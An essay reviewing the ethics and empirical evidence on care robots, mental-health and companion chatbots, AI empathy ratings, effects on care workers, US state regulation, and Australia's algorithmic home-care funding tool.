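Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, object to care robots because they involve deception. They imagine a home for older people where robots do the washing, feeding, monitoring and entertaining, and residents need never deal with any human except one another. The website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies calls this the "Carebot Dystopia". The residents might be quite happy, so Sparrow and Sparrow have to explain what would be wrong with their happiness.

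1. People who feel loved or cared for by a robot usually do so because they believe, perhaps unconsciously, that it has feelings for them.
2. That belief is false.
3. It is wrong to comfort people by encouraging a false belief of this kind.
4. So it is wrong to build robots that comfort people in this way.

Robert Sparrow had already applied this reasoning to robot pets in *The march of the robot dogs*, where he condemned their design "in so far as it presupposes or encourages this delusion". The argument is therefore strongest for a person with dementia who takes the robot for a living animal. Montemayor and colleagues would rather arrange supervised visits with real pets, or use AI to put the person in touch with other people.

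The objection that caring machines deceive their users is weaker when a user knows she is talking to software. Sparrow and Sparrow can reply that she unconsciously holds a false belief, but the same might then be true of anyone who cries at a film.

Meacham and Studley point out in *Care is in the Air* that human carers pretend too. A nurse may use a soothing voice to calm a frightened child, whatever she feels. Care can therefore involve some pretence, but the nurse's case differs from a machine's because the child is right that a person is there, even if wrong about her mood.

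### If the machine behaves like a carer

The philosopher John Danaher's ethical behaviourism judges a robot's moral status by its performance. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) summarises the principle as roughly equivalent consideration for roughly equivalent performance. The same reasoning can extend to whether robots care.

1. A patient's grounds for believing that a nurse cares about her lie in how the nurse behaves.
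2. A machine could behave, reliably and over a long time, as a caring nurse does.
3. The patient would then have the same grounds for believing that the machine cares.
4. So she would be as justified in treating the machine as caring as she is with the nurse.

Judging care by behaviour sets a high standard. The machine would have to respond when the person it looks after stops eating, and withhold reassurance when she ought to be worried. Twenty minutes of pleasant conversation would not be nearly enough, and neither would a physical benefit. Wagner describes the "love glove", a latex glove filled with warm water that hospital staff placed in the hands of isolated COVID-19 patients. The patients' blood pressure fell and their oxygen levels rose, but nobody concludes that the glove cared. A behaviourist can agree, because the glove did nothing else that a carer does.

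This argument is weakest in claiming that the patient has only behaviour to go on, since she also knows that the nurse is a human being with a body and brain similar to hers. Developers train chatbots on human writing, so one would expect chatbots to express sympathy fluently whether or not they felt any. The same kind words are therefore weaker evidence of concern when they come from a chatbot. A patient may reasonably reply that she needs good treatment more than evidence about anyone's feelings, and for many tasks she would be right.

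### Care within a relationship

Another defence of machines rests on how people perceive them. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that people in practice treat others as moral agents because of how they appear and perform, without inspecting their inner states. On this view, a machine can have a real place in moral life through how people encounter it. Van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015) explain in *Machine Medical Ethics* that Coeckelbergh also locates good health care in carers' skill in engaging with patients. A new machine may make carers less careful, or it may lead them to develop new skills in handling both the technology and the patient.

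Meacham and Studley ask whether a machine can help create an "environment of care". Their argument has four steps.

1. People have no access to one another's inner states.
2. They nevertheless form caring relationships with one another, and with some animals.
3. So a caring relationship does not require access to inner states.
4. So a machine that moved and responded in the right ways could help create an environment of care.

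Something can matter even if nobody can check it. For example, it matters who printed a banknote even if a shopkeeper cannot tell a perfect forgery from a real one.

Meacham and Studley have a better argument in their account of meaning, which borrows an example from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. When a man shouts and gestures in anger, the anger is between him and the person he is shouting at, not hidden behind his face. They think care works the same way. An environment of care needs movements that show attention to signs of vulnerability, respond appropriately and give the person reason to expect that this will continue. They see no reason in theory why a machine couldn't make such movements.

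They find this compatible with three of Tronto's four qualities but have trouble with responsibility. Responsibility seems to require someone whom others can sanction, and a sanction may mean nothing to a thing with no concern for its own existence. Their easiest solution is to drop responsibility and require only a reasonable expectation that the care will continue. This gives up too much, because a patient most needs someone responsible when the care stops.

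In *What makes AI 'intelligent' and 'caring'?*, De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues (2021) suggest examining the "ethical human-machine system" as a whole rather than asking whether a machine on its own is ethical. A robot could then contribute to an environment of care while a person in it remained responsible.

### Whether people owe the machine anything

Pasandi and Pasandi's four-tier RELATE framework applies relational thinking to a machine's moral standing, meaning what people owe to it. In this framework, moral consideration arises from relationships, comes in degrees and depends on what a system can do within a relationship, such as adapt and sustain engagement. Pasandi and Pasandi don't claim that any current system is conscious. They add that any consideration for a machine must take account of the environmental impact of running it.

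| Tier | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Tool use | A calculator or search engine | Designers have the usual obligations to users |
| 1. Instrumental relation | A recommendation system | Users should know that it adapts to them, and how |
| 2. Affective relation | A chatbot with lasting memory that mirrors emotions | Designers answer for the bonds that users form |
| 3. Deep relational bond | A companion app with a steady persona and a romantic or therapeutic role | The system receives "graduated moral consideration" |

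In 2022, after months of conversation with Google's language model LaMDA, the company's engineer Blake Lemoine declared that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later fired him for breaking company policy. Pasandi and Pasandi place this case in tier 2. They think both sides were so focused on whether LaMDA was conscious that they did not ask how its design had helped convince a trained engineer.

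This is a good reason to regulate companion apps, but it doesn't establish that the apps have moral standing. Even at tier 3, Pasandi and Pasandi appeal to the power that a system built to create attachment has over an attached user, which supports duties to the user. If standing came from relationships alone, a chatbot would lose it when its last user stopped using it. *Steward, but not care for, artificial intelligence* takes the opposite view, that AI cannot be owed moral concern because it lacks "stake-bearing vulnerability", meaning that nothing is at stake for it. Showing this would be decisive, but whether anything is at stake for an AI depends on the disputed question of its inner states.

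### A student at midnight

Kimani (2026) takes a middle position in *Cared for But Not Cared About?*, using the example of an anxious student who feels overwhelmed at midnight and opens the university's mental health chatbot. The chatbot replies sympathetically, and the student feels heard, calms down and gets to sleep.

Kimani insists that this comfort is real and accepts trial evidence that such systems can reduce distress. The chatbot detected the student's distress and responded to it, and the student felt better, so the exchange contains partial versions of several of Tronto's phases. But nothing in the exchange ensures that anyone has assessed how serious the distress is or taken responsibility for making sure the student gets help. Kimani uses "engineered care" for technology designed to make people feel cared for when the system takes no responsibility for them, and "engineered comfort"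 for the feeling it produces.

Coeckelbergh's view suggests the objection that nothing is missing if the student feels heard, sleeps and willingly comes back. Kimani answers that being cared for partly means being in a relationship with somebody who has recognised your need and accepted some responsibility for it. The relationship is part of the good, not just a way to produce a feeling. The test is therefore who, if anyone, has taken responsibility for this student, which can be checked publicly without asking what goes on inside the chatbot.

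Suppose two students at different universities have identical conversations with software one night and sleep equally well afterwards. At the first university, a counsellor reviews the night's worrying exchanges each morning and has time to phone people. At the second, the software records that the user was satisfied. By Kimani's test, only the first student is being cared for, though neither could have told the difference that night. They might notice it three weeks later, when both have stopped going to lectures and only the first gets a call.

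However, a student who knows that a counsellor may read their conversation with a chatbot might say less, or not open the app at all. Kimani notes that telling a chatbot about distress can feel easier than telling a person. A university could let students choose whether to share their conversations, but some of those who most need a call from a counsellor would refuse.

Kimani does not oppose using chatbots where human help is scarce, but objects when an institution treats comfort as proof that it has met the need. Institutions are tempted to do this because chatbots don't get tired and require nothing in return, and a university can use them to offer the same reassurance to thousands of students at once.

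Naming a responsible person isn't enough either. Kimani describes AI systems that phone patients after discharge, while a nurse selects the patients, starts the calls and reviews the results. One vendor's slogan is "the AI is the tool; the nurse is the clinician". But the nurse can act on the results only if she has the time and authority, and a system that selects what to carry over from earlier calls may leave out something she needs to know.

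Kimani's test seems the most useful for deciding whether to buy such a system. It shows what a patient would be missing even if the machine behaved perfectly that night, though it doesn't prove that machines can never care.

### Raising AI to care

Some researchers want to use care as a model for alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) describes proposals by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the writer Brian Christian. In Gopnik's view, a good caregiver supports a child's growing ability to act independently rather than steering the child towards a fixed outcome. Christian sees alignment methods moving in this direction. Developers first coded behaviour by hand, then designed rewards, then had systems learn from human demonstrations and later from people's judgements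 of which output was better.

Christian thinks this resembles caregiving in two ways. Developers are raising something that must eventually act by itself in a changing world, and if AI becomes more capable than people, it will be in the position of looking after them. On this account, a true carer sometimes goes against what a person wants now for her own good. That is normal with a toddler, but Tronto's warning about paternalism applies when the person is an adult. Gopnik's emphasis on independence offers some protection, because one can ask whether the care leaves the person better able to run her own life.

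Rousse worries about what machines will do to people's own ability to care. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "human enfeeblement" for the danger that people will forget how to run their civilisation once machines do it for them. Rousse thinks the deeper danger is that less and less will matter to them, and wants designers to move "from catering to caring". Caring, on this view, consists of skills that need practice: being open to what unexpectedly matters, putting a vague concern into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and coordinating with others through requests and promises.

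Suppose a woman feels uneasy about her father's care home and asks a program to write a complaint. The program could save her an evening by drafting the whole letter, but she may work out what is bothering her if it first prompts her to describe what she saw. Rousse offers no measurements of people losing such skills, and her father might prefer that she send the letter that night. Still, designers could study how the two approaches affect the people who use them.

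Rousse also observes that caring in this broad sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business. An AI system would not be safe merely because it cared deeply about something. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a more specific proposal in a keynote at the Ai4 conference in August 2025, where he called for giving AI "maternal instincts". According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), Hinton thinks people can coexist with a superintelligent AI that has its own intentions only if it cares about them more than about itself. The paper turns this into a requirement that crossing a "care boundary" must never be worthwhile for the machine, however much it would advance the machine's own goals. It adds that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, learning care from many sources as people do.

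Care ethicists have reasons to be wary of this picture. Critics who called care ethics a slave morality had in mind just such a carer, designed to put herself last. Kittay treats looking after dependants as work that society must support, and calling it an "instinct" tends to obscure that. A boundary that the machine must never cross also sounds more like what Tronto calls protection than like care. It could keep everyone alive without anyone asking them what they needed, which Hinton might accept because his concern is survival.

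### Who gets to say what care is

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. Green, who directs research at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, writes in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* that Anthropic asks the models to have good personal values, to care genuinely, and to attend to users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity. Green objects that technology companies are defining care without the people who give and receive it.

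Green worries about "care-washing", in which a company uses caring language to disguise conduct that serves its own interests. Green also fears that people will expect less of care once they accept that technology can provide it, and that governments and companies will give carers fewer resources while borrowing their moral authority. *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, by Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, makes the case at greater length. Donald Macaskill heads Scottish Care and Anna Steffeney heads FamTech.org, a technology hub for the care economy, so the criticism comes partly from within the care sector.

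Care-washing is a charge about conduct, so the wording of a constitution can't settle it. It would help to know what a model does when a lonely user wants to talk all night, and whether the company would accept losing revenue if ending the conversation were kinder. Green also claims that no technology can replicate care, which Meacham and Studley would dispute. But the complaint about who defines care doesn't depend on that claim, because even if a machine could care, a home-care worker would still know things about the job that the machine's developers don't.

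Green's institute is working with FamTech.org on minimum standards for AI in caregiving, and with Audrey Tang on a framework that draws on Tronto. Sparrow and Sparrow proposed something similar in 2006, with deliberation involving older people as the ethical test for robots in aged care. Such a process would need special efforts to include people with dementia, who may find it hard to take part in a meeting and are among the most likely to believe that a machine's affection is real.

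## Judging robots and chatbots that offer company and comfort

Whether or not a machine can care, it may still calm a frightened resident or help a student sleep, and researchers can measure that. They have run trials of robotic pets and therapy chatbots, and have asked thousands of people to rate the replies that doctors and chatbots wrote to patients. Many of them report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary):

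*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *SD*

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With an effect of 0.5, the average person who got the machine does better than about 69 per cent of those who didn't. The effect depends a good deal on what those other people got instead, which in these studies ranges from a nurse to a place on a waiting list.

### Robotic pets in dementia care

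Paro is a robot shaped like a baby seal that moves and makes noises when someone strokes it. Its Japanese developers modelled it on animal-assisted therapy. In 2017 Moyle and colleagues published a large Australian trial that compared Paro with usual care and with a version with its robotic features disabled. Scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not clearly differ between the Paro and usual-care groups, which together had 271 residents.

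Later trials have not settled the matter. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* combined four Paro trials with 484 participants and found an effect on agitation of 0.32 in the robot's favour. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.07 to 0.71, so the true average could be zero. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects that might occur in a new setting, ran from −0.26 to 0.89. A home that buys a Paro on this evidence might see a large benefit or slightly more agitation. One of the clearest positive results in the pool comes from Petersen and colleagues, who studied 61 people and used a scale designed for anxiety rather than agitation.

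*From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* reports results that look more favourable, from Ong and colleagues, who pooled 14 studies with 1,256 people. They found a statistically significant reduction in agitation, but their effect of 0.38 is close to the other effect, and their greater certainty comes partly from including other robots and even lifelike dolls. They also found improvements in positive mood (0.43) and social interaction (0.49), but no significant change in depression, anxiety or quality of life.

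This looks more like the effect of a pleasant activity than of a treatment. Enjoyment is a good reason to offer a resident a robotic seal or a singing session, but it doesn't justify cutting anything else they receive.

A resident's calm can also be hard to interpret. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* describes a pilot trial by Pu and colleagues (2020) with 43 Australian residents who had dementia and chronic pain. Observers saw fewer signs of pain in the Paro group, and these residents used less as-needed medication, but staff ratings of pain did not differ between the groups. Residents are better off if the seal distracts them from pain, but if it only makes them look more comfortable, a nurse may overlook someone who needs painkillers. A trial this small can't show which is happening.

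Trials also have to separate the robot's effect from that of the person who brings it, because a carer who sits beside a resident during each session provides extra human company. Some Japanese trials are closer to what a short-staffed home would do. In *An RCT assessing the effects of varying exposure times*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2025) put Paro on a table in a communal area for an hour once or three times a week, and measured the burden on carers as well as residents' symptoms. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* reports a trial that kept staff out of the sessions as far as possible.

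### Chatbots for therapy and company

Therapy chatbots have produced larger effects than robotic pets, though mostly in trials with weaker comparison groups. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, while the others were on a waiting list. Therabot's users improved more, by roughly 0.85 standard deviations for depression and 0.8 for anxiety. Clinicians and researchers read the chatbot's messages after it sent them and could contact a user if something went wrong. The trial is therefore good evidence for a supervised chatbot but much weaker evidence for an unsupervised one.

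Yahagi and colleagues used a harder comparison, randomly assigning 100 surgical patients to a consultation with ChatGPT or with a nurse before their operations. Kimani reports that the ChatGPT group felt significantly less anxious, found the information clearer and had more confidence in their decisions. ChatGPT succeeded here at a task with a clear purpose and an end date. Kimani also cites reviews which find that mental health chatbots have modest benefits, that there is little evidence these benefits last, and that repetitive answers frustrate users.

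Whether chatbots relieve loneliness seems to depend on how people use them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but let them decide how long to talk. The people who talked most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialised less with other people.

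Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Fang and colleagues randomised the type of chatbot but not the hours of use, so they can't tell how much each explains the association. The association is still useful to a care home, because a resident who spends four hours a day talking to a tablet may need a visitor.

Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 people aged 20 to 25 living in the United States what a good chatbot would do for someone in distress. Many of their answers involved other people. One participant had described a difficult person to a chatbot and asked how to raise an important subject without provoking them, and how to leave the conversation if necessary. Participants also worried that chatbots could discourage give-and-take between friends and leave users with more of the work of maintaining their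 relationships. With only 17 participants, the study is more useful for design ideas than as evidence of effects. Still, it suggests that trials could measure whether the user later spoke to anybody, which few do.

### Why AI replies seem kinder

In 2023 Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 questions that doctors had answered for free on a Reddit forum. Clinicians then rated both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them. They rated 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the doctors'.

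Others have repeated this result many times. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 comparisons, of which 13 favoured AI and two, both in dermatology, did not. They could pool 13 of the studies, and calculated an effect of 0.87, or about two points on a ten-point scale. All of the pooled studies used ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, so the gap may be different for current models.

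Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of a reply's words from the effect of its supposed author. Each of their 1,454 participants imagined being the patient, read one of 65 questions from Ayers's collection with a reply by a doctor or by ChatGPT, and was told, sometimes falsely, that a doctor or a chatbot had written the reply. The table shows the average empathy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

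| | Participants thought a doctor wrote it | Participants thought a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT wrote it** | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| **A doctor wrote it** | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing the label moved the rating by about 0.3 points, while changing the text moved it by about one point. Readers rated ChatGPT's text higher under either label, but they rated both kinds of text lower when they attributed them to a machine.

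Trained assistants who did not know who had written each reply then looked for what made the difference. ChatGPT's replies contained more reassurance and more signs of listening to the particular patient. The largest difference was that the doctors seemed more rushed (effect size 1.82), which is not surprising, since they were answering strangers online, unpaid. The comparison is better evidence of how those conditions affect doctors' writing than of whether doctors or ChatGPT have more feeling for patients.

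Longer responses also tend to get higher compassion ratings, according to *Empathy AI in healthcare*. In one of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not differ significantly from theirs.

People consistently value empathetic replies less when they are labelled as AI. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies, which the researchers labelled as human or AI. People found the replies labelled as human more supportive and felt better after reading them. This advantage shrank when they suspected that the human had used AI to help. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports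 that some people would wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot could answer at once.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between human and AI replies, all truthfully labelled. In the first three studies, participants read about a situation, such as arriving to visit a father who has just died, and picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI". They chose the human deck 57 to 62 per cent of the time, but rated the AI replies they received higher than the human ones and thought the AI had put in more effort. A fourth study, in which 148 people described events from their own lives, found the same pattern.

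The size of the AI's advantage depended on who wrote the human replies. In the first study, five undergraduates each wrote 40 replies, and AI scored almost 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the third study, crisis responders and other people chosen for their skill wrote the human replies, and the gap fell to about 0.2 points. A quarter of participants in the first study chose the AI deck most of the time, so the preference for people was not universal.

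For a care provider, the choices seem at least as important as the ratings. A person may reasonably prefer a clumsy letter from a friend to a well-phrased one from a machine, because the friend took the trouble to write it. A clinic that secretly sent AI-written sympathy under a doctor's name could get the highest score in Ruben and colleagues' table by misleading the patient into thinking the doctor had taken that trouble.

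### What an empathy score measures

In *The Risk of Empty Empathy Talk*, Assing Hvidt, Cairns and Simonsen (2026) object to this whole line of research. According to Kimani's summary, the studies ask people to rate the empathy of text taken out of context, using a single unvalidated question. The paper concludes that automated empathy is hollow because no embodied emotional life lies behind it.

Their complaint about measurement is well founded. Howcroft and colleagues found that 14 of their 15 studies used unvalidated measures, and judged six to be at serious risk of bias. Nearly all the raters were observers or stand-ins for the patient. The other study used the CARE scale, a validated ten-question instrument for consultations. ChatGPT still scored higher than neurologists, but by only 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. This gives some reason to suspect that better measurement would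 shrink the gap generally, though one study isn't enough to show it.

In a separate paper, *Digital health communication beyond computations*, Simonsen and Assing Hvidt (2026) describe what a text-only comparison leaves out. They observed a nursing-home nurse reading a message from a GP, and a GP writing to a patient. Each drew on memories of the patient and workplace routines as well as the words on the screen. A GP's message such as "same as last time, ring me if it gets worse" would score badly on an empathy scale, but it might be exactly right for a patient who remembers last time.

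The further claim that machine empathy must be hollow is harder to defend from this evidence. Kimani thinks it ends the inquiry too early, since patients' relief is real and has consequences. The usual health-care definition of empathy, as communicated understanding, also does not require the writer to have a body. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* objects to machine empathy on different grounds, arguing that patients can justifiably expect mutual recognition in a clinical encounter, and that honesty and respect for autonomy depend on it. This expectation would explain why people care who wrote to them even when the words are the same.

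A machine can also help a clinician write. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Thirty health professionals gave high empathy scores to an estimated 85 per cent of the AI drafts revised by a physician, against 43 per cent of the explanations written by a physician alone and 42 per cent of those written by AI alone. The scenarios were hypothetical and came from a single centre. But when a physician revises the draft, the family gets better wording and a doctor who has read every line and can answer questions about it.

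### Whether machines free carers' time

Promoters of care technology often promise that it will give staff more time with patients. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* warns that the reverse could happen, and AI could supply the "empathy" while exhausted staff do technical work. Workplace evidence gives some support to both claims.

In Japan, people aged 65 and over make up 29.1 per cent of the population and care homes struggle to hire and keep workers, so the government promotes robots. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) analysed a national survey of Japanese nursing homes. Because homes that want robots may differ from other homes in many ways, the study used differences in regional subsidies to isolate the robots' effect. Homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and had less trouble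 retaining staff. This counts against the fear that robots simply replace carers, though it doesn't show how the carers spent their time.

In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes what he saw at a care home that tried out a lifting robot called Hug, the humanoid robot Pepper, and the robot seal Paro. Staff soon stopped using Hug because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in. Staff had to monitor the use of Paro too, because one resident became so attached to it that she had trouble eating or sleeping without it. Wright concludes that the robots made more work for carers and tended to take over the sociable parts of the job.

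These findings can both be true. Many of the devices in the national survey were monitoring systems or lifting aids, which may make a night shift easier, while two of Wright's three robots were meant to entertain people or keep them company. Wright studied one home closely, and other homes may have different experiences, but a robot that someone must supervise is an expensive way to save labour.

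Nurses who visit people at home have similar doubts. For *Navigating artificial intelligence in home healthcare*, Karnehed, Larsson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 nurses in two Swedish municipalities about wound care. The nurses said that existing digital systems had not reduced their workload, and one estimated that she spent between half and three-quarters of her time on systems and documentation. They feared that AI would add to this work. AI was still rare in Swedish home care, so this was a prediction, but they based it on years of earlier promises.

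The nurses did see uses for AI, such as tracking how a wound heals. They also wanted better ways to share information with home-care aides and wound experts. Patient-security rules, which more advanced software wouldn't remove, stopped staff even within one municipality from reading one another's digital records, so nurses phoned or met in person.

Gjerstad, Gjerstad-Sørensen and Teig interviewed 17 municipal managers, care staff and technology suppliers in Norway about pill dispensers, GPS trackers and alarms for *The impact of welfare technology on care ethics* (2025). Managers found the financial savings hard to achieve, and one said the municipality did not necessarily cut staff. They were more confident about quality. Some patients who used to watch the clock for their morning medicine could now go out when they liked.

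Staff worried about what patients lost when a dispenser replaced a visit. A patient who manages alone may need closer follow-up because nobody is there to notice a decline, and several informants thought technology could make older people lonelier. Staff therefore reviewed each patient's use of the dispenser as circumstances changed, and said patients could always refuse it. This is close to what care ethicists ask for, but Gjerstad and colleagues interviewed no patients or relatives, so the evidence that patients could refuse comes only from the providers.

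Centre for Care's *AI in care* (2025) argues that the economic benefits of digital technology in care have been assumed more than shown. It also considers the factory work behind that technology. A British government paper described "Charlotte", who had a stroke and regained control of her lamps and fan through Amazon's Alexa. *AI in care* compares her case with that of a 17-year-old who worked ten hours a day, six days a week, in a supplier's factory, putting protective film on about 3,000 Echo Dots a day. Tronto's question of who does the work of care, and on what terms, applies to that factory as well.

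Automated systems can leave nurses with extra work that the accounts don't record. Kimani draws on the sociologist Alison Pugh, who describes how workers in automated services end up fixing the automation's mistakes. A nurse may spend twenty minutes calming someone alarmed by an automated message. If the system's report counts the message but not the twenty minutes, the manager sees a saving. A fair trial of such a system would record how carers spend their whole shift.

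### When nobody else is coming

A defender of these machines can accept everything above and still ask what the person would have without them. The World Health Organization estimates a global shortage of 5.8 million nurses, and even Norway, one of the world's richest countries, is short 4,650. Someone awake and frightened at four in the morning may have nothing but a chatbot to talk to.

Human care can also be worse than none. According to the World Health Organization, two in three staff in institutions for older people report having committed some form of abuse in the past year, including psychological abuse and neglect as well as violence. A robotic seal does not verbally abuse residents. Critics who compare machines with a patient, well-rested nurse are using a standard of care that many residents rarely experience.

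Some people would choose a machine even if a good nurse were available. Members of the public in *Cautious optimism* said they might tell a machine things they would hide from a doctor for fear of judgement. Gjerstad and colleagues heard of patients who disliked night checks, especially if they shared a bedroom, and a supplier described people as "almost imprisoned" by several visits a day just to receive a pill. Healthcare workers surveyed by Londoño and colleagues thought a machine could protect someone's dignity during a transfer. Care ethics tells carers to respond to the needs people express, which sometimes include being left alone.

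This reply is strong enough to defeat the case for a general ban. It also affects how to interpret the trials. A waiting list is the right comparison for a person who would otherwise get nothing, though researchers often criticise such comparisons because almost any attention beats none. Heinz and colleagues' result is good news for that person, but a hospital that plans to replace its counsellors needs a trial that compares the chatbot with counsellors.

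The figures on abuse are weaker evidence for companion robots than they seem. These robots don't wash or feed residents, who still depend on the same staff for the tasks during which much abuse happens. A resident might tell a chatbot about abuse before telling anyone else, but that helps only if a person reads the conversation and can act on it.

Governments and employers influence staff shortages through pay, training places and staffing levels. A manager on tonight's shift can't change any of these and is right to use what is available, but the shortage is a weaker excuse for the minister who sets the budget.

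Zhan's idea of the "care-patch" fits this difference. In *I Really Feel Heard by AI*, Zhan follows a Chinese migrant woman who turned to a chatbot when she was distressed in China and the United Kingdom. People who could listen were scarce, slow to reach or hard to approach without her feeling like a burden. Zhan calls the chatbot a patch, a temporary repair where care has "frayed or failed". It steadies someone until more lasting support is available, but it does not replace human relationships or fix the conditions that caused the distress.

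On this view, the woman's relief matters, but it doesn't prove that she has enough support. The weakness is that the patch is meant to last only until a better arrangement comes, and for some people none ever does. Zhan's account doesn't by itself establish how long is too long, so someone has to set a date for reviewing the lack of support that the patch covers.

### When a supplement has become a substitute

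Kimani argues that institutions cross a moral line when they let comfort replace care. They may do this by buying a system for its satisfaction scores without asking whether anyone follows up, by treating a chatbot as an adequate answer to a staff shortage, or by letting it reassure people who have no reliable way to reach a professional.

Suppose a university has a three-week wait for counselling and introduces a chatbot. A year later, 90 per cent of users say they are satisfied, but the wait has grown to six weeks because the university has not replaced a counsellor who left. The satisfaction score does not show this. A governor should also ask for the waiting time, the number of counsellors, and how many students a person reached after the chatbot referred them. In a care home, the equivalent figures are hours of human company and the number of residents who asked for a visit and didn't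 get one.

A fall in demand for counsellors might mean that the chatbot had helped people with milder problems, which would be a success. It might also mean that students had stopped expecting anyone to be available. Staff could find out by phoning some students who used the chatbot often but never asked for an appointment.

The company selling the system may not welcome such a check. Green points out that the more people use these systems, the more personal data companies can extract and monetise, and that in care this data records people's vulnerability. A contract that pays by the hour of conversation rewards the company for the heavy use that Fang and colleagues associated with loneliness. The buyer could pay for successful referrals instead, but the company might then refer everybody.

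Some American states have begun to legislate. Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative and support work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or issue treatment plans that the therapists have not reviewed. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials.

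California has focused on keeping people from mistaking software for a human. AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI developers and deployers from using titles or phrases that imply that a licensed human clinician is giving the care or advice. Another law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services.

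The Illinois rule protects people from unsupervised treatment, but it may also take away the only help that some of them would have used, and Heinz and colleagues' results are reason to take that loss seriously. California's rule on titles takes very little from users, since a chatbot can be just as comforting without calling itself a nurse. Both states still broadly allow products sold as wellness or companionship. A university could call its chatbot a "wellbeing companion", disclose that it is software, and give out a crisis number when a student mentions suicide, yet employ nobody to notice that the student has logged on at midnight for three weeks.

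## Judging algorithms that decide how much care or treatment a person gets

Some of the software that most affects care never interacts with the person who needs it. Governments and insurers use formulas to decide how many hours of help people get at home, or whether to pay for a treatment. Such a formula can matter more to a frail woman than any companion robot, because it determines how often a human carer visits her. In Australia, for example, the government now requires the people who assess older applicants for home care to accept the funding level a computer calculates.

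### From an assessor's answers to a budget

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a digital questionnaire that an assessor fills in while talking to an older person, at home or by telephone. The assessor records what the person can do for themselves and what help they already have, and uses one or more of 11 clinical tests of areas such as memory, mobility and continence where they seem relevant. An algorithm then calculates the person's funding under Support at Home, a national program that began in November 2025.

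*FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a collection of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released on request, describes three layers in the calculation.

1. The first covers the person's functional abilities, such as washing and dressing.
2. The second covers how well his present arrangements meet his needs.
3. The third covers "compounding factors", which make his situation more complex than that of others with similar results on the first two layers.

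The Australian Government's *Aged Care Rules 2025* count these factors as significant if together they indicate "significantly higher care needs" than those of people with similar scores. The formula allows for individual differences through regression equations, which are weighted sums whose weights come from past cases.

The algorithm usually assigns a person to one of eight levels. Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from a company in the care market, lists annual budgets from $10,731 at level 1 to $78,106 at level 8. Moving from level 4 to level 5 adds $10,001 a year, almost as much as the whole level 1 budget. The algorithm can also direct someone to a more basic program or find them ineligible for continuing help. A second algorithm sorts people who qualify into four priority categories, from urgent to standard, which affects how long they wait.

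The department tested the questions for three months in 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The consultants Taylor Fry, who reviewed the data, thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before it affected anyone's funding. They assumed that a person might still make the final decision, and said it was outside their task to judge whether the system could work without one. They also noticed that fewer than 3 per cent of participants (at most 660 people) completed each of three scales, one for depression and two for incontinence, probably because the others did not meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors also seldom used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

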